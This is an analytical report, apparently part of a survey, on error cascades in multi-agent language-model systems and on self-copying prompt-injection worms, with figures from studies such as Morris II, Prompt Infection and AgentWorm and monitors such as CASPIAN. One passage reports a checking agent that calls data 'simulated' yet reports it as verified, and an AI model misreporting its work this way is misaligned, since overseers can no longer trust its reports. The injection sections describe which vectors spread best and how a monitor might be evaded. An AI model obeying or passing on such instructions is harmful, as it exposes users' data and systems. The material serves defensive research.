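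If an agent draws a false conclusion from a set of fare rules and passes on only the conclusion, it looks the same to a second agent as a checked fact. A third agent may then give a price that depends on the false claim without stating it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, therefore count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output either states the claim or would no longer hold without it. Searching the messages for the original sentence would find only the outputs that state it.

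### Multiplying the odds along a chain

In the simplest model, each agent passes an error on with probability a, so the error survives k steps with probability a^k. The chance that it survives five steps is 59% if a is 0.9 and 3% if a is 0.5.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured a similar probability for findings in general, true or false. In records of research agents, 550 searches returned exactly one result, and the agent's next message used that result 57% of the time. At that rate, a finding would survive three steps 19% of the time. Some of the ignored results were probably irrelevant, so important findings may survive more often.

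He argues that extra layers of agents lose information but protect the top agent. With 400 findings, a single agent has to read them all, while the top agent of a two-layer team reads 20 summaries. But this protects the top agent only from mistakes that the lower agents leave out of their summaries.

The a^k model assumes that agents form a single line. In practice, one agent may send a mistake to several others, and an agent may receive the same mistake from several colleagues. If each of three colleagues independently has a 50% chance of convincing it, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. The model also leaves out feedback, as when the first agent reads its own mistake in a colleague's summary and takes it as confirmation, and correction, as when an agent accepts a claim and later corrects it.

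### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues built a model that includes all three. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the false claim by round t. In the next round,

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

Here β is the chance that one colleague's message convinces the agent, and δ is the chance that a convinced agent later drops the claim. The product runs over every colleague j whose messages agent i reads, and the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them convinces agent i.

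In the model, a single mistake spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections reinforce one another. For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4. Fitting the model to groups of this type gave β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the first agent to adopt the claim would convince about 1.5 others in the next round, and hardly any agent would drop it.

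The rule fails for a one-way chain. It predicts no spread, because ρ(A) is zero when no message returns to an earlier agent. But the fitted β for chains was 0.92, enough to carry an error to most of the agents. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

The experiments used six frameworks, which are programs for coordinating agents. In the first experiment, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's built-in instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

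How far a false claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs several workers, a false claim reached the whole team when it started with the supervisor, but had an infection rate of only 9.7% when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, which has a similar structure, the rates were 100% and 15.9%.

A second experiment put the false claim into ordinary messages instead of built-in instructions, using tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. When the claim was simply stated, it rarely reached the final result, except in MetaGPT, where it did in 46.7% of runs on the mathematics problems. When the claim was presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final result in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52% of runs in CrewAI.

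The complete spread in the first experiment was therefore probably due in large part to agents' trust in their built-in instructions. The false authority in the second experiment was deliberate, but an honest mistake can gain false authority by accident. For example, the travel company's first agent might misread the airline's policy and then write "according to the airline's policy".

Xie and colleagues also claim that a mistake becomes harder to correct the longer it stays in the system. That is plausible, but their measurement does not show it. They counted the rounds of contaminated text before someone stepped in, and found 1.0 for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. The count would rise with any delay, even if the mistake were no harder to correct.

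### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues tested a remedy, a program that reads every message before the next agent does. It splits the message into individual claims and compares each with a record of claims it has confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the program can look it up or forward it with a warning.

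In "speed" mode the program only adds warnings to uncertain claims. In "balanced" mode it looks up uncertain claims from influential agents, such as the one that writes the summary, and in "strict" mode it looks up all uncertain claims. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim.

| Protection | Results free of the false claim | Results both free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
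|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as speed mode and produces five more usable results per hundred. The paper's summary gives 89% as the minimum share of runs protected, but that figure is speed mode's average. Speed mode's lowest rate was 58%, in runs that used LangGraph and a claim presented as policy.

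In a separate test, Xie and colleagues let the program detect false claims but not block them. Only 3% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without protection. Logging a warning is therefore not much use unless something also stops the message.

The program looked up claims in a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built. A company's records would cover fewer of its agents' claims, so more claims would pass with only a warning.

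### Predicting the spread from single agents

Testing every possible team would take many runs, so Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use measurements of individual agents to try to predict how far an error will spread. Their method, REPA, first runs a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error added. A judge model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From many such pairs, REPA estimates how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input.

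REPA predicts the effect on the whole team by multiplying the responses along each path and adding the products. Suppose the first agent passes on 80% of a change to two others, which pass on 50% and 25%, and a final agent passes on 90% of everything it receives. The predicted change in the final answer is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.54, or 54% of the original change. This extends the a^k model to teams that branch and to agents that respond differently. REPA itself uses a small matrix for each agent instead of a single number, because one kind of error can turn into another.

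Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six types of team, including a chain, a debate and a vote. The main tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. REPA ranked the test conditions well by how much an error changed the final output. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measurements, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The best simpler method, which ignored team structure, got 0.36 to 0.58.

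REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than that simpler method, which was off by 0.25 or 0.26. A developer could use REPA to choose between two designs but not to promise a customer a specific error rate. It also predicts changes in the text, which do not always make the answer wrong.

The same experiments measured how often the final answer was right. A factual error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In these tests, a common-cause failure (the shared error) did far more damage than a cascade from one agent. Even the strongest model lost 21 to 33 points to the shared error.

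### Finding the agent where an error began

When a team gives a wrong answer, the agent with the worst output is not necessarily the one at fault. Suppose agent A's work gets worse by 0.5 on some scale and agent B's by 0.6. If B normally inherits 90% of any decline in A, then 0.45 of B's decline came from A and only 0.15 originated in B, so the fault is more likely in A.

REPA does this subtraction for every agent and picks the agent with the largest remainder. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time, REPA found the right agent 77% of the time, while picking the agent with the largest decline was right 43% of the time. In a related test, disabling an agent lowered accuracy to 17%, and restoring only the prompt REPA picked raised it to about 31%, close to the healthy team's 32%. But the subtraction requires a healthy run for comparison, which an investigator may not have after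 a real failure.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied only the records of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs involved questions that required web searches or calculation. For each run, a copy of Claude read the whole record and noted where the decisive error began, where agents reused it and what might have stopped it.

The errors began early, typically after 18% of the run. In 40 runs the first error was a wrong decision, and in 25 it was an invented fact or result. In ten others, a manager agent garbled or replaced the task when handing it to its team, so the agents worked on the wrong question. The median error made five recorded hops before the failure became visible. In 85 of the 95 runs, the error crossed into another part of the system, typically from one agent's beliefs into a message and then into another agent's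 action.

The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that an agent corrected after one or two steps. Its figure of five hops therefore does not show how far errors usually travel, and the study cannot provide a value for a.

In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence, although it was in an agent's input. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried a different next step and kept the false belief, so the problem came back.

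Nobody has checked how often human readers would agree with Claude's notes. For 88 runs, human readers had already marked a decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude, which was looking for the first error, chose the same step in 40 of these runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier choice can be correct, because the first error may come before the decisive step.

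A text search, which does not depend on Claude's reading, showed that the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. An investigator who looks only for a faulty agent can miss a fault in the surrounding software.

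### When a chain weakens an error

Errors can decrease as more agents work on an answer. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. A program split each answer into claims, compared them with reference facts, and scored the answer from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (completely unsupported). In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

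Part of this improvement probably came from the choice of models. The paper's averages are consistent only if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third in the main experiment. The last answers may have been better simply because Llama 3 scores better on this test. In a separate comparison of orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last and 0.42 when it wrote first, which suggests that the chain also helped.

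The agents removed some true statements along with the false ones. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% in chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one agent to the next and found that 35% were corrected versions of a false claim, 19% were weaker versions, 21% were unchanged, 7% had become worse and 11% had disappeared.

In the a^k model, these shares give an a of roughly 0.29 if only unchanged and worsened claims count as surviving, and roughly 0.48 if weakened claims count too. Either way, few errors would survive five steps, whereas most would survive in the chains of Xie and colleagues, where β was 0.92.

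The difference probably arises mainly because the next agent could check some claims but not others. Any of the three models may have learned how photosynthesis works, and each had the original question. No model can learn from its training whether a particular company has moved its data, so an agent that reads an outdated notice has little reason to doubt it. Checking also depends on the type of work. Reid and colleagues point out that mistakes in software show up quickly because programs can test the output, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it.

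The two studies also measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, while Xie and colleagues followed one false claim. A team can make its answers more accurate on average and still pass on an important mistake. The travel company's fare rule is more like the data notice than like photosynthesis, so a longer chain is unlikely to correct a mistake about it unless a later agent rereads the rule.

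### Agreement when some members are faulty

Since around 1980, computer scientists have studied how a group can agree when some members are faulty. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease called this the Byzantine generals problem, after their example of generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A member with a Byzantine fault can behave arbitrarily, and may even send conflicting messages to different members. The three researchers proved that if messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f such faults, so tolerating one faulty member requires a group of at least four.

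A group of three cannot tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose A tells B that the flight is on Friday, and C tells B that A said Saturday. Either A told them different days or C is misreporting A, and B cannot tell which. The same argument applies to any larger group with at most three times as many members as faulty ones. It can be divided into three subgroups, each small enough to be entirely faulty, which are then in the same position as A, B and C.

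With four members, a second round of messages solves the problem. Suppose A is faulty and says Friday to B and D but Saturday to C. The other three tell one another what they heard, so each ends up with two reports of Friday and one of Saturday, and all three choose Friday. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each have A's message, one honest report and D's false one, so they still choose what A said.

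Digital signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit, as long as messages arrive within a known time. C could not claim that A said Saturday without showing a message to that effect signed by A.

For language-model agents, the important limitation is that the protocol does not check whether the agreed value is true. It ensures only that all the sound members settle on the same value, and that this is the sender's value if the sender is sound. If the travel company's first agent misreads the fare rules and sends the same mistake to everyone, it has still followed the protocol, and the others will agree that the change is free. The guarantee also holds only if there are no more than f faults, and a mistake that all the agents share can cause more faults than any f the designer had planned for.

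### Voting and shared errors

A company might instead have several agents answer the same question separately and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The majority is therefore wrong at most 2.8% of the time. The true rate can be lower, because two wrong agents may give different answers and form no majority. But if all three always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and running the two extra agents costs more without reducing errors.

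Most real groups are somewhere in between. If the agents share one outcome on half of the questions and are independent on the other half, the rate is at most 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for larger groups. If every pair of N voters has a correlation of ρ, their votes vary as much as those of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

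independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of extra agents can raise this above 2.

Tests of real models show that their errors are strongly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If each question had three wrong answers, random guessing would give about 33%. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This gap is weaker evidence of shared errors, because a vote counts poor models as much as good ones. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

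An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer, or shared a basic design. A reviewer from another developer is therefore a better choice than a second copy of the same model. But two different models can still make the same mistake if both read the first agent's summary. Giving the reviewer the airline's original fare rules would probably help more.

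Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. On a mathematics problem, four of ten agents may reach the right number while the other six each give a different wrong answer, and the right answer still gets the most votes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting among repeated answers from one model raised its score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. The travel company's question has only two possible answers, free or not free, so every agent that gets it wrong votes the same way.

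## Hostile instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

The mistakes in the last section spread because agents accepted what other agents told them. An attacker can exploit the same trust with a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. Suppose a hotel's confirmation email contains a line telling the travel company's assistant to send back other customers' itineraries. The assistant needs only the dates from the email, but its model receives the email and the company's instructions as one sequence of tokens and may follow either.

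Most injections stop at the agent that reads them. A self-copying injection also makes that agent write the instruction somewhere another agent will read it, so the attacker only has to reach the first agent. The travel assistant might repeat the line in a message to the airline's agent, which might repeat it to other travel companies.

### Three demonstrations from 2024

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early example of self-copying instructions for email assistants. A worm is a program that spreads across a network on its own, and they named theirs Morris II after the first internet worm, which a Cornell student wrote in 1988.

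Morris II spread in two ways. In one, the assistant stored incoming emails and looked up relevant ones whenever it drafted a reply. The hostile email stayed in the store until the assistant retrieved it, and the reply then carried the instruction to the next person's assistant. In the other, the email program used the model's output to decide what to do next, so the hostile email could make the program forward it immediately. Neither method required the user to click on anything.

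Cohen and colleagues tried the worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, a model that also reads images. They ran it on virtual machines on their own laptops, against an email program they had written. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the updated study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one set-up, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The January 2025 revision also presents a filter. Cohen and colleagues report that it detected every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, an office that handles 10,000 harmless emails a day would get about 150 false alarms.

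In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied teams of agents working on one task. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the attack, and the others refined the answer. In some teams every agent saw all earlier messages, and in others each agent saw only some of them. With partial histories, an ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent. A self-copying injection did get past it, although its success rate was about 20% lower than with full histories.

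Copying sometimes made the attack less effective. Stealing data required at least three agents to cooperate: one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to write code that sent them out. In larger teams with full histories, the ordinary injection was about 8% better at stealing data, probably because copying gave each agent another step to get wrong.

GPT-4o was easier to infect than the older GPT-3.5, which often failed to carry out the hostile instructions properly. Lee and Tiwari write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks, but the figure comes from a breakdown of failed attacks. It seems to be a share of those failures, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o resists most attacks.

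Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of different sizes in which agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The instruction reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. They conclude that the spread becomes more efficient in larger groups, but in any exponential process the number of turns grows more slowly than the number of agents. If the number of infected agents doubles every turn, a town five times as large needs only 2.3 more turns.

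The infection also depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by a model's 1-to-10 rating of their importance. When the attack also manipulated this rating, the instruction scored 10 and reached every agent. Otherwise it scored about 2, and the infection died out after three turns.

The third demonstration, *Agent Smith* by Gu and colleagues, used an image instead of text. According to its subtitle, a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast", meaning it gets them to break their safety rules. If the number of infected agents doubled every round of conversation, one would become a million in 20 rounds. Lee and Tiwari note that the attack needs agents with tools for retrieving images, and they do not count it as self-copying.

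### Tests on agent platforms in 2026

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent that can use files, commands and chat accounts. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The test copies ran on one computer and exchanged messages over a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected the first agent, after which the agents acted without human help. A trial succeeded if the victim saved the hostile instruction in its settings, carried it out after a restart, and passed it on when it answered a harmless message.

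Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The last column of the table includes agents that passed on the instruction without carrying out the harmful action.

| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts | Instruction passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

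The instruction travelled as a web link, as an add-on package or directly as text. Add-ons worked best, with 82% success. In chains of up to five hops, 96% of hops succeeded with add-ons, 86% with links and 74% with text. The model had to rewrite the text at every hop, and the instruction gradually became vaguer and less commanding, whereas a link stayed the same.

OpenClaw's sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach, stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle. An adapted attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform, succeeded in 57% of 60 trials.

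*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of injection on a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's design cut the injections' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which examined spread between platforms, reports that letting an agent read can be more dangerous than letting it write. Traditional integrity rules are based on the opposite assumption. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) covers a different danger, an AI-driven worm that breaks into computers through software flaws.

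There is much less evidence of spread outside a laboratory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 prompt-injection incidents, includes three AI worms. One of them, AgentHopper, was a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still described Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one that anyone had observed on public email systems. The message board of OpenAI's agents ran on real servers in July 2026, but the agents built it to cooperate, so it does not show an attacker's instruction copying itself. These sources document no public outbreak, but they do not rule one out, and an outbreak among private assistants might leave no public record.

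### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R. Here it is the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects. If each infected agent messages four others and 30% of them copy the instruction, then

R = 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

Each generation is on average 20% larger than the one before, so the outbreak can grow, but it can also die out early by chance. An outbreak starting with one agent dies out with probability q. For that to happen, each of the four recipients must either ignore the instruction or start a branch that dies out, so q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴, which gives a q of about 60%.

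A filter that stops half of the copies lowers R to 0.6. The expected total, including the first agent, is then

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

To bring R below 1, the filter only has to stop more than 1 − 1/R of the copies, or 17% in this example.

In Morris II, about one in five messages infected a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that wrote to ten others before its owner cleaned it up would infect two on average, so R would be 2.

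Zhang and colleagues estimate an R of 4.2 for Minimax by multiplying its 84% success rate by an assumed five contacts. Their figure counts new infections per cycle, whereas R normally covers the whole time an agent stays infected. They assume that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. If an infected agent met new agents in every cycle, a filter would have to stop almost 99% of the copies to prevent growth. Even if people clean up half of the infected agents in each cycle, the projection levels off with 37 to 58% of agents infected, depending on the model.

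The choice of success rate is also debatable, because the rate includes repeated attempts but leaves out agents that pass on the instruction without carrying out the harmful action. For Kimi, the paper's estimate is 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 per cycle. Using only first attempts gives 1.1, and using the share of agents that passed on the instruction gives 2.75.

### Hubs, shared memory and identical models

Multiplying contacts by a copying rate assumes that agents contact one another at random, that all are equally susceptible and that the instruction never changes, none of which is true of real systems.

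Suppose 95 agents in a group of 100 message two others each, and five supervisors message 42 each. The average is still four. But if agents also receive messages in proportion to the number they send, the instruction is more likely to reach a supervisor. The average number of contacts in the formula then has to give way to the average of the squared contacts divided by the average:

R = 0.3 × 92/4 = 6.9.

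Protecting the five supervisors would do far more good here than protecting five ordinary agents.

Shared memory has a similar effect. An agent that writes the instruction into a memory that 50 others read exposes all 50 to it with one action. Replacing that agent leaves the text in memory, where it can infect the replacement. A filter that checks only messages between agents will miss it.

The average copying rate is misleading when all the agents run the same model. A rate of 30% could mean that each agent has an independent 30% chance of copying any instruction, or that 30% of instructions work on every agent. The second is more plausible when the models are identical. In that case, if each agent contacts four others, R is 4 for an instruction that works and 0 for one that doesn't, and an attacker with access to the same model can find out in advance whether an instruction works.

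The instruction may also change as it spreads. It can fade, as the text did in the OpenClaw chains, or the attacker can replace it once a filter can recognise it.

Who can lower R depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The travel company can filter every message between its own agents, but on the open internet it can protect only its own side of each conversation.

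### Monitoring influence between agents

A filter that reads one message at a time can miss an attack whose individual messages look harmless. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, present a program that looks for the pattern of spread while the agents are running:

1. It records four channels: messages, shared memory, tool use, and running data such as response times and errors.
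2. For every pair of agents and every channel, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict the other's current behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts.
3. It combines these estimates into a table of who influences whom, and computes the strengths of the two strongest patterns in the table, λ₁ and λ₂.
4. It gives a provisional warning when λ₁ and the sum of the two are rising and λ₂ is catching up with λ₁.
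5. It confirms the warning at once if it finds a strong enough path through the agents. Otherwise it waits to see whether the pattern lasts.

Suppose λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.9. The gap, 1 − λ₂/λ₁, shrinks from 0.8 to 0.25. If the program cannot confirm the warning at once, it monitors for 1/0.25 = 4 turns and raises the alarm if the warning held in at least half of them.

The rules also require either a sudden shift in the pattern or activity in several channels. As published, this requirement has no effect at the moment of a warning. The program detects a shift by checking whether the relative rise in λ₂/λ₁ is larger than the absolute rise. This is always true because the ratio is below 1 before any rise, so every provisional warning passes the test.

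The estimates also measure prediction, which is weaker than causation. If two agents react to the same outside event, one slightly later than the other, the earlier agent could appear to have influenced the later one.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios in each of four agent frameworks, or 2,908 runs in total, 676 of them harmless. The agents normally used GPT-5.4. The attacks included hostile instructions, corrupted tools and colluding agents, so the results do not measure performance on self-copying instructions alone. The table shows results for one framework, AutoGen.

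| Method | What it examines | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Single messages | 28% | 20% |
| PromptArmor | Single messages | 36% | 25% |
| Language-model judge | One turn | 41% | 22% |
| Language-model judge | Ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Language-model judge | The whole run, afterwards | 71% | Not applicable |
| BlindGuard | The network of communication | 65% | 52% |
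| CASPIAN | Four channels over time | 87% | 79% |

Across all four frameworks, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 74% of attacks within five turns. When it could use only messages, both figures fell to 61%.

The program also identifies the agent where the attack entered, the one that amplified it most and the one that relayed it to others. In the three frameworks with published results, it identified the entry point in 73 to 86% of successful attacks, but all three roles in only 33 to 51%. On average, it confirmed attacks 1.5 to 2.7 turns after onset, and the monitoring added less than 1% to the running time.

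To set the false-alarm rate, Venkatesh and colleagues scored each finished run by its strongest sign of spread, then chose the threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless runs. The early-detection figures come from the live program, which uses the fixed rules above instead of that threshold, so the 5% rate does not apply to them. The paper does not report how often the fixed rules raise false alarms.

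Five turns may also be too late for a small team. All ten agents in Lee and Tiwari's town had the instruction by then, although turns there differ in length from turns in these tests. A message filter detects fewer attacks than CASPIAN, but it can block a message before the next agent reads it. CASPIAN has to wait until one agent has influenced another, so an operator could sensibly use both.

Venkatesh and colleagues did not test CASPIAN against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker might spread the instruction slowly, so that its influence resembles ordinary teamwork, or use a channel the operator does not record. Spreading it slowly would limit the attack, because each infected agent would reach fewer others before someone cleaned it up.
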